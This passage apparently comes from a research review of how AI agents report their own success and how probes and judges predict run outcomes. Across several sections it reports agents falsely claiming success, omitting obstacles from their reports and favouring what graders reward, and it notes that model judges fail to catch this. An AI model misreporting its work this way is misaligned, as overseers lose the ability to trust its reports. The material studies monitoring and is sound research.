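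This method shows that the run failed and that the agent claimed to have done something, but it doesn't check the claimed action against the database. An agent could truthfully report a refund and still fail the run because the customer also needed an exchange.

The other benchmark, AppWorld, avoids this problem. Its agents write programs that operate simulated apps for everyday tasks such as shopping, playing music and making payments. When an agent finishes, it can record a status of "success" or "fail" in a database, and unit tests separately check whether it changed the apps as the task required. The status is a claim about the whole task, so nobody has to interpret the agent's wording.

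Two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data always recorded "success" when they finished. Advani excluded those designs, along with runs that recorded no status. Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". This is a share of failures, so it doesn't mean three-quarters of all success claims were false. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Among the more recent models on tau2-bench, the share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

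The rate also varied by task. On tau2-bench, false successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. The simulated customer in telecom tasks can check and change the state of the system, which may stop an agent from closing a case too early. Advani could not rule out other explanations because only one domain had this kind of customer.

False success made up a larger share of failures on easier AppWorld tasks: 88.2% at the lowest of three difficulty levels, 76.0% at the middle and 70.1% at the highest. Advani attributes this to agents doing too little work on easy tasks before they claim to have finished. At the lowest level, runs with a false claim averaged 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for honest failures. At the highest level, runs with a false claim averaged more calls than honest failures, 51 compared with 34, so too little work can't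 explain the false claims on hard tasks.

Another possible reason is that these percentages leave out successful runs. An agent that notices a mistake on an easy task can often correct it, and the run then counts as a success. The remaining failures would mostly be ones the agent never noticed. That would raise the rate on easy tasks even if agents were no more inclined to claim success there.

### Why model judges miss false success

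Developers often use another language model to judge whether an agent has succeeded. Advani tested five judge models on tau2-bench with several prompts, including one that told the judge to work through a checklist. No combination separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

The judges seem to treat confident language as evidence that the work is done. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30. A perfect judge would score about 0.5, because neither group completed the task. The lower scores mean the judges consistently rated the false successes as more complete than the honest failures. The closing message is only part of the problem, though, since the best result, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with that message removed, was only 0.64.

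Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.54. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because every run was either a false success or an honest failure. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a judge that correctly called every run a failure would get an AUROC of 0.5.

A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did much better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. A reviewer who inspected only the 10% of runs with the highest scores would catch 72% of the false successes using the classifier's scores and 13% using the best judge's. Transcripts therefore contain signs of false success that the judges don't use. But some of these signs are specific to one kind of work. The classifier's AUROC fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

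### Reaching the goal and declaring it

An agent can also succeed without reporting it. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, built a benchmark called VIGIL that scores success and the reporting of it separately. A model controls a simulated robot in a house and receives only images from the robot's viewpoint, with no signal of whether an action worked. To finish, it must issue a report, such as "success" or, if the task is to check a lamp, "on" or "off". A program compares the report with the state of the house.

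Two models that reach the goal almost equally often can differ greatly in how often they report it. Across 1,000 tasks, Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%. Doubao both reached the goal and correctly reported it in 37.1% of tasks, compared with 17.4% for InternVL. In 201 of the 399 runs where InternVL reached the goal, it kept going, mostly moving around the house, until it ran out of steps.

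Other models made the opposite mistake. GPT-5.4 ended with a false report in 54.0% of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 69.9%. Some of these errors occurred on tasks that asked only about the state of a visible object, where GPT-5.4 succeeded 72.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 45.6%.

Chen and colleagues then measured how far each agent had got when it falsely reported success. Across ten models, 65% to 88% of these reports came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had not moved closer to the target or changed any relevant object. The agent may have misjudged what it saw, or it may use "success" as a default way to end a run. Chen and colleagues say their benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

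In their next experiment, they told the agents after each action whether the target was out of reach or the path was blocked, but not whether the task was complete. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, which suggests that its way of ending runs was not completely fixed. But its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points, and more of its runs ended with no report. GPT-5.4's rate of false reports fell by only 3.6 points.

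More feedback doesn't always prevent false claims. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot text feedback on whether each grasp or placement had worked. On a task that involved swapping a mug and a cube, DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 75.5% of 306 attempts but reported success in all of them. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also reported success in some failed runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in all 16 of its attempts.

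The robot stored its reports in a memory it could search in later runs, so a false claim could become a misleading example of how to do the task. Shaji and colleagues suspect this is why memory did not consistently improve performance.

### Search tools, code tools and confidence

The kind of tool an agent uses may affect how confident it is in a wrong answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They compared three versions: one without the tool, one instructed to use it, and one trained by reinforcement learning to use it. The table shows the average stated confidence on questions that all three got wrong.

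| Questions | Tool | Without tool | Instructed to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Xuan and colleagues argue that search results are noisy and can make a wrong answer look well supported, while running code gives definite feedback that can expose an error. The results fit this explanation, but every search question was factual and every code question was mathematical. The difference could therefore come from the subject as well as the tool.

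The model also remained very confident in its wrong answers when it used code. A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. In the calendar example, the agent's own test passed because it tested code unrelated to the bug.

### Training self-reports on final outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to correct running estimates by rewarding accurate ones. At every step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose an action and stated its confidence, c, that the whole run would succeed. The outcome, Y, is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. The main part of the reward for confidence comes from the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error:

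reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Under this rule, an agent maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is p and the agent states c, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p. For an agent with a 20% chance of success, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.35.

In each round of training, the agent attempted four tasks, six times each. The training method, GRPO, reinforces steps that receive more reward than the average for their group of attempts. Hathidara tested four versions of the confidence reward, each with an extra term that affects how widely the estimates spread.

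On ALFWorld, the agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 after training, while its success rate stayed at about 20%. Much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs last longer. A predictor that always predicted 5.7% would have almost no calibration error and an average squared error of 0.054. The trained agents' squared error was little or no better, at 0.044 to 0.054.

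Training did improve the agent's ability to distinguish successes from failures early in the run, raising the AUROC for the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Before training, 49% of the early steps in the top tenth by confidence came from successful runs, compared with 56% to 66% after training.

Hathidara then checked whether the agent had learned to recognise tasks it would fail or attempts that were going badly. The check used within-task AUROC, which compares only successful and failed attempts at the same task. Over the first three steps, it was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and no version of the reward improved it significantly. The agent had mainly learned to recognise, from its first step, which tasks it was likely to fail. However, these comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

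The training method helps explain this result. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step of that task. The agent can learn that the task is hard, but it can learn how good attempts differ from bad ones only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent did learn something about individual attempts. Within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but not over the whole run. Every attempt at a game starts from the same description, so the first-step gain must come from the action the agent had just chosen.

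Xuan and colleagues used a similar reward for search agents' confidence in their answers, and found a risk in combining it with a reward for being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the agent loses the squared error of its confidence, then any answer given with zero confidence earns 0, whether it is right or wrong. An agent could therefore settle for giving wrong answers and reporting zero confidence in them. Their alternative gives every correct answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0. Training reduced the calibration error by up to 68% and improved AUROC by up to 17%, with accuracy close to that of agents rewarded only for correct answers.

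### Belief, habit or training reward

A model may falsely claim to have completed a task because its assessment of the evidence wrongly favours success. It may also write a success message out of habit, because runs usually end with one. Training rewards could produce either the wrong assessment or the habit, so they are a possible cause of both rather than a third alternative.

The clearest evidence that agents report success out of habit comes from agents whose claims never vary. The two AppWorld designs always recorded "success", so their reports gave no information about the outcome. Neither did DeepSeek V3.1's reports in the swapping task. But a habit of ending runs with a success message can't explain why the reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues were overconfident, since they had no run of their own to finish. Stating a high number may be a habit too. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts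 averaged 99%, so they could barely vary between tasks.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Lack of information is an unlikely explanation, because an agent that tries to open a missing file receives an error message. The effect of the instructions suggests that the problem lies at least partly in how the models report their work, although the instructions may also have led them to check it more carefully.

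The judges in Advani's study preferred confident false claims to honest admissions of failure, so training an agent to satisfy such judges could teach it to make false claims. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". He bases this impression on using the model and reading other users' reactions, which don't establish how the behaviour arose.

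Rewarding correct answers can make a model more or less confident in its wrong ones. In experiments by Xuan and colleagues, training a model to use search raised its confidence in wrong answers, while training it to use code lowered that confidence. Hathidara found that a reward can also change an agent's self-reports without changing how often it succeeds.

Several experiments could help to separate these explanations:

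- Let the agent end its run without stating a result, then ask separately whether it succeeded. If it now admits failures that it would otherwise have reported as successes, the original claims were probably a habit of format.
- Change one tool result in the agent's history, for example from "refund issued" to "refund rejected", and leave the rest alone. A claim based on the evidence should change with it.
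- Give the agent the option of a costly final check. An agent that is unsure of its work should use the check more often than one that is confident, whatever its closing message says.
- Train two copies of a model with the same rewards for completing tasks, but penalise false claims in only one. If the two succeed equally often and only the penalised copy stops making false claims, the reward controls the reports independently of the agent's ability.

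When an agent claims success, a probe on the model's hidden state at that moment could add evidence about whether the agent succeeded, but only if the probe detects something other than the model's readiness to make the claim.

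## Task difficulty: knowing which task is hard, not which run will fail

A success probe reads difficulty if its score depends on the task but not on how the current run is going. A task's difficulty for a given model is the share of repeated runs in which that model fails it. In the calendar example, the model might fix the bug in nine runs out of ten. A probe that reads difficulty would then give a score of 0.9 to every run on that bug report, including the run in which the agent edits the wrong file.

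To test for this, researchers need repeated runs of the same task by the same model, some successful and some failed. The difficulty is the same for all the runs, so a probe that ranks the successes above the failures must be using other information. Within-task AUROC measures how often the probe ranks a successful run above a failed run of the same task.

### Why pooled AUROC hides the difference

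AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs that a predictor ranks correctly, with a tie counting as ½. In a pool of runs from many tasks, some pairs share a task and the others don't, so the pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two parts:

A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

Here w is the fraction of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. A_within is the AUROC over those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC over the rest. If the pool contains several models, a pair counts towards A_within only if its runs share both task and model.

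A run-blind predictor uses information about the task but none about the current run, so it gives every run of a task the same score. Each same-task pair is a tie, which counts as ½, so A_within is exactly 0.5 however well the predictor predicts task difficulty, while A_cross can still be close to 1.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified that concern the web framework Django. An agent attempted each task ten times. It solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a 90% chance of success and every run of the second 10%. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs:

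| Successful run from | Failed run from | Number of pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct |
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |

The AUROC is (81 + 18 × ½) / 100 = 0.90, although the predictor has no information about any run. In the formula, w is 0.18, A_within is 0.5 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.99.

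If each of N tasks has s successes and f failures, then N·s·f of the N²·s·f success-failure pairs share a task, so w is 1/N, or 0.2% for 500 tasks. In practice w is even smaller, because tasks the agent always solves or always fails contribute no same-task pairs.

A pooled AUROC can still reflect what happens in a run. A monitor that recognised failing runs would score them below successes on other tasks too, which would raise A_cross. But knowledge of difficulty also raises A_cross, and the pooled figure doesn't show which of the two produced the increase. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) compares the problem to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses inside each group, and notes that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods.

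### Repeated runs by coding agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both quantities on public collections of agent runs, all of which contain repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. Most of the tasks are software repairs, but LiveClawBench covers ten kinds of assistant work.

| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs | Model-task combinations with both outcomes | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
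| SWE-agent | Three Llama-3 models | 3,591 | 80,036 | 926 | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 1,741 | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 500 | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 500 | 5,000 | 203 | 0.068% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 5,000 | 174 | Not reported |

In every collection for which they report w, more than 99.93% of the pairs compare runs of different tasks or different models.

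To measure how well difficulty alone predicts a run's outcome, they built a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the same model failed the same task in its other runs. The oracle's pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent collection and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. Difficulty was also predictive outside coding, with a median AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent configuration on tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark.

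Leaving out the current run keeps its result from leaking into its own score, but it reverses the ranking within a task. In the first Django task, the one failed run would get a failure rate of 0 out of 9 from the other runs, while each successful run would get 1 out of 9. The oracle would then rank every same-task pair backwards and score 0. For within-task comparisons, the researchers therefore use the task's failure rate over all runs, which is the same for each run and gives the oracle a score of 0.5.

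The oracle shows how well a predictor can do with the results of earlier attempts. For a new task, a predictor must estimate difficulty without them, and a simple one does much worse. A classifier given only the bug report's text and the software project's name scored 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, the difficulty and subject labels that the benchmark's designers had assigned to each task gave 0.826 on their own.

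Adding information from the run itself improved surprisingly little on predictions based on task difficulty. On LiveClawBench, a predictor that used only the results of the model's other attempts at the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.726 for one that used only the entire current run. Combining them gave 0.923.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same pattern in other researchers' monitoring systems. EarlyEval, a published tool for predicting an agent's result early, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.5, because runs of the same task are identical until the agent acts. After one step, the within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52. By the end of the run, the pooled AUROC had risen to 0.77, but the within-task AUROC was still below 0.58.

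They also rebuilt Automata, a system that summarises a run as movements between a small number of states, and found another source of inflated scores. Its developers had tested it after a fixed fraction of each run, such as the first quarter. Nobody can know when a quarter of a run has passed until the run is over, and the length of a run is related to success. The rebuilt system scored 0.630 at the 25% point, but 0.566 at a fixed turn where it had seen about as much of the run.

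### Probes on the agents' hidden states

Behaviour might be a poor guide to what the model has computed, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained linear probes on hidden states to predict whether a run would succeed. They used the Laguna and Qwen runs from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, which include the exact tokens each model processed. They fed those tokens back through the model and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the agent's 1st, 3rd, 5th and 10th turns, at four depths in the network.

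Within tasks, the probes averaged 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. After correction for the number of combinations tested, one Qwen probe was significantly above chance, at 0.551, and no Laguna probe was.

A classifier given only the number of tokens so far, the logarithm of that number and the number of turns did better than the probes on the pooled measure. For Laguna, it beat the best 2,048-dimensional probe by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. Its within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503. After one turn, much of the token count comes from the prompt, so the classifier can learn that tasks with longer descriptions tend to end differently from tasks with shorter ones. This can't separate two runs of the same task.

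A result near 0.5 could also mean that the study was too small. For Laguna, 142 tasks with both outcomes remained after the researchers excluded runs of more than 16,000 tokens, which needed too much memory. The standard error of the within-task AUROC was 0.0193. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the true value must be about 2.8 standard errors from chance, which is 0.5 + 2.8 × 0.0193 = 0.554. The study could easily have missed a within-task AUROC of 0.53, but it would almost certainly have detected one of 0.60.

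The experiment has two other limits. Turn 10 is early for these agents, whose median run on these tasks takes 55 steps for Laguna and 39 for Qwen. The probe results were also not strong even when pooled across tasks. Laguna's pooled AUROC was near 0.62, about 0.11 above its within-task AUROC, while Ruan and colleagues report up to 0.86 after the first round of TextCraft. The coding experiment therefore shows that early hidden states hold little linearly readable information about whether an individual run will succeed, but it doesn't show how much of a strong pooled result would remain if difficulty were held constant.

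### How good a monitor must be before stopping runs pays

An operator can use a predictor of task difficulty to decide where to allocate computation. But stopping a run and retrying the same task makes sense only if the predictor can show that the current run is worse than the next one is likely to be.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two uses by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy chooses a task. The simulation draws one of that task's recorded runs at random and subtracts its tokens from the budget. If the run succeeded, the simulation marks the task as solved and removes it. The policy's score is the number of different tasks it solves before the budget runs out.

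On the Qwen runs, with a budget of 2 million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53.0 tasks on average. A policy that updated its estimate of each task's success rate as it went, and favoured tasks with a high rate per token, solved 162.0. A fixed ranking based on Laguna's success rates solved slightly more, 166.6, because much the same tasks are hard for both models (the correlation between their success rates is 0.863). A policy given Qwen's true success rates solved 172.9. All of these policies except taking turns were also given the average number of tokens each task used, which a real operator wouldn't know in advance.

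Stopping runs early did not help. The researchers chose a threshold for the rebuilt Automata monitor on 250 of the Laguna tasks, then tested the monitor after five turns on the other 250. A policy that only stopped runs solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than one that chose tasks well, and no more than one that took them in turn. Adding the monitor to the policy that chose tasks well led to 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks solved, but none of these decreases was statistically distinguishable from zero.

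They then replaced the real monitor with simulated ones whose within-task AUROC they could set. Stopping runs after five turns began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and at about 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, the AUROC needed rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. Real monitors at this stage scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens, probably because a policy with a small budget uses it on easy tasks, where there are few failing runs to stop.

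These thresholds don't contradict the savings that Ruan and colleagues obtained, because those savings were relative to letting every run finish. The replay tests whether stopping runs early adds anything for an operator who already chooses tasks well.

### An early-reasoning probe, taken apart

Models that reason at length about mathematics provide a clearer test of a strong probe. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) examined how early such a model's hidden states predict whether it will reach the right answer. Qwen3-8B attempted 1,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, half easy and half hard, once each, always choosing the most probable token. After various numbers of reasoning tokens, David trained a linear probe on the average of the last four tokens' hidden states.

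After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the best classifier based on reasoning length and next-token uncertainty. David concluded that a reasoning model assesses its own chance of success within a few tokens, and that on hard problems it often recognises it is failing but can't correct itself.

Because half the problems were easy and half were hard, the probe's score could reflect task difficulty. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor that knew only which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. When David scored the probe separately on each half, its AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. The probe therefore detects more than the easy-hard division, but it may still be detecting difficulty, which also varies within each half. With one run per problem,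 w is zero, and no analysis of these runs can measure A_within.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt the probe on data that allow the comparison. Another researcher had released 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, at each of 128 MATH problems. Bulut ran the recorded text through a compressed copy of that model to recover the hidden states. The pooled score used eight attempts at every problem, and the within-problem score used all 256 attempts at the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures.

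| Reasoning tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The pooled result after four tokens almost exactly matches David's, yet the same probe can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same problem. The 95% interval for the within-problem figure is 0.466 to 0.527, so the probe picks up at most a very small within-problem signal on average. For comparison, scoring each attempt by the success rate of the other 255 attempts at that problem gives a pooled AUROC of 0.981.

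The pooled score also falls quickly as the model writes. Bulut describes the early signal as an echo of the prompt, since the first few hidden states still carry information about the problem, while later ones mostly reflect the text the model is producing. But David's probe stayed at around 0.8 for more than 100 tokens, so the reconstruction reproduces only the early result. The two studies used different models, and Bulut's probe was trained on 128 problems instead of 1,500, which may have been too few to separate difficulty from the other information in the later states. Information about the task also doesn't always fade. In the coding agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could still identify which software project the agent was working on.

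Bulut suggests that difficulty could account for many other published results. Across 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems, the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem predicted each attempt's result with an AUROC of 0.873. For 92% of the problems, that rate came from just one other attempt. Published probes of reasoning models score between 0.79 and 0.95, so difficulty could produce such scores, though this doesn't show that it did in any particular study.

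When each task has only one run, researchers can instead check whether the probe improves on a predictor that sees only the question. Bulut fixed the analysis in advance and tried this on new runs by two small models. The question-only predictor scored 0.83, and adding fifteen measurements of the model's internal activity over the first 512 tokens raised the score to 0.85. The test set contained 33 runs, and the interval for the difference was −0.054 to +0.167, so the measurements could be useless or moderately helpful.

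### The same split in a model's token probabilities

A signal that needs no probe also mostly reflects task difficulty. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a model favours its top choice for each token. They took the gap between the scores of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token and averaged it over the whole response. Five open models answered competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions many times each.

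The correct response had a larger gap than the incorrect one 80.1% of the time when the two came from different questions, but only 58.3% of the time when they came from the same question. On average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC of 0.799 barely reflected the weaker same-question result.

The two kinds of information also appeared at different points in the response. The first 1,000 tokens were nearly as useful as the full text for ranking questions by how often the model got them right. Short openings were close to chance at distinguishing correct from incorrect responses to the same question. The last part of the response was the most informative for that task, but the signal was still modest, with an AUROC of 0.633 over the tokens of the final answer.

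Zhou and colleagues used the openings of responses to decide how many responses each question needed, instead of always sampling 256 and taking the most common answer. This cut the number of generated tokens by 82.4%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 78.71% to 78.44%. Giving more weight to responses with confident endings then raised accuracy to 79.54%. A signal that mostly reflects difficulty can therefore be very useful for allocating computation, though not for judging a particular response.

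### Where information about the individual run appears

Hidden states and behaviour contain some signal about the individual run, but it is faint early in the run. A probe trained on a pool of tasks may overlook this signal, because learning difficulty is the easiest way to reduce errors. Both teams tested for this. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor directly on same-task pairs from the SWE-agent runs, using the agents' behaviour, and it reached only 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five. Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, which removes whatever is constant for that problem. The new probe was at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 after 32 and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54.

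How well a probe can tell failed attempts from successful ones varies by problem. Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, and three of them gave clear results after four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. The first two are well above the scores from shuffled labels, but the third is close to the highest shuffled score, 0.76. In the first two problems, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model sometimes answered without reasoning, which the probes could detect in its hidden states from the start. Failures were rare in all three problems, totaling 84 of the 2,178, so these problems hardly affect the average.

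The signal also grows as a run proceeds. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC of a behavioural predictor rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Both figures cover the same runs, so the rise can't come from short runs dropping out. In the Laguna and Qwen collections, behaviour was uninformative in the first ten turns, but its AUROC reached 0.656 over complete runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that this explains the success of FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that stops and restarts failing coding agents. It raises no alarms during the first 20 steps, and it reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4%.

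Weaker agents are easier to predict. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC fell as the models became more capable, with a rank correlation of −0.662. The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.832, and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. Each figure comes from roughly 60 pairs of runs, so individual models could easily be ranked wrongly, but the SWE-agent runs show the same trend. After ten turns, the AUROC was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. For Qwen3-Coder-480B on SWE-rebench, it stayed near 0.5 for at least twenty turns.

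A weak agent may fail in visible ways, such as repeating a command or ignoring an error, while a strong agent's failed run can look much like its successful ones. If so, monitors tested on older agents will look better than they would on current ones. But the models differ in more than capability, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues present the trend only as an association.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) offers the best evidence that hidden states carry an early signal of success that task difficulty can't explain. The model, Ouro-RLTT, passes each token through the same stack of layers four times. Kirin gave it logic puzzles and trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not stated an answer by then. Across 73 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct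 attempt higher 74% of the time (95% interval: 64% to 83%).

A simple classifier given only the words of those 48 tokens did equally well, at 75%, so the information was available in the text. In most pairs the wrong attempt went on to state its answer sooner, and the probe's advantage came almost entirely from those pairs. In the rest it was right 52% of the time. The probe may therefore have been detecting which attempt would answer sooner. The result didn't clearly carry over to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, where the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, or to an earlier version of the model, where it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly. Both intervals include chance.

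Probes do better once the work is finished. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on six diffusion models, which write a program by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. In comparisons of passing and failing programs for the same problem, the probes' best scores ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82. A probe scored 0.677 on Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right.

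To check that the probes weren't responding to style, Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and compared versions that passed the tests with versions that failed. The probe for one of the diffusion models still scored 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the best layer was picked using the same data and some comparisons involved as few as 19 problems. The models' own token probabilities did about as well as the probes. But task difficulty can't explain any of these scores, since every comparison is between programs for the same problem.

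### Which positive results difficulty can explain

Some well-known probes measure how hard a question is for a model but can't show whether a particular attempt has gone wrong. Di Cicco, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* all used the hidden state at the end of the prompt. This state is the same for every run with that prompt, so the within-task AUROC of these probes has to be 0.5.

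Task difficulty might explain the probe results for agents, but most studies haven't tested this. Ruan and colleagues could test it with the repeated runs they already have. *Goal-Drift Probes* needs the same check, and so does *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, whose held-out tasks and shuffled labels don't control for difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on the same runs, but their weak results don't show whether difficulty explains the original ones. Their probes predicted the final outcome from the first ten turns, while the original probes judged the program as it stood at any point in the run.

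Comparisons that hold the question fixed can rule out task difficulty as an explanation. Examples are the work of Miglani and colleagues, Lu's paired answers, and the within-task gains Hathidara found in text adventures.

In one study, the probe's errors suggest that it was not tracking task difficulty. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a correctness probe on two Qwen3 models solving hard mathematics problems. It reached an AUROC of 0.81, versus 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using only features of the written text. They then sorted the failed attempts by restarting the model from the bare problem and from many points along each attempt. They called a failure a capability gap if almost no restart succeeded from any point, and a near miss if restarts still succeeded from points up to the end of the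 attempt.

A probe that tracked difficulty would predict success most often for near misses, which occur on problems the model can solve, and least often for capability gaps, where the model finishes with a wrong answer to a problem it can hardly ever solve. This probe did the reverse. At the end of the attempt, the larger model's probe still predicted success for 47% of near misses but about 80% of capability gaps.

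## Confidence and readiness to commit

If the probe trained by Subhnil and colleagues wasn't measuring difficulty, it may have been measuring commitment, meaning how ready the model is to stand by its answer instead of withholding it, revising it or looking further. That readiness doesn't always match whether the answer is right.

A model's commitment to an answer can also differ from its stated belief in it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares how much models report believing an answer with how strongly they report they would defend it if challenged. Preference fine-tuning, which trains a model towards responses that people or other models prefer, increased commitment with little change in reported belief.

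### Why commitment can pass for correctness

Suppose a model would stand by 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. A probe that detected only this willingness, scoring the answers the model would stand by high and the rest low, would have an AUROC for correctness of 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.85. Testing the probe on held-out questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal that it detects willingness rather than correctness.

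Comparing wrong answers that the model would commit to with right answers that it would withhold can show whether a probe tracks correctness or commitment. A correctness probe should score the right answers higher, while a commitment probe should score the wrong ones higher. Lu selected similar pairs, but sorted them by the model's judgement of each answer rather than by whether the model decided to use it.

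### Answer first, then commit or abstain

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, collected such decisions from four models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They answered multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder set from which Kumaran took science and mathematics questions. Each question involved three steps:

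- The model chose an option without reasoning in writing. Kumaran recorded the probability it gave to that option, after rescaling the probabilities on separate questions to match observed accuracy. This was the log-probability confidence.
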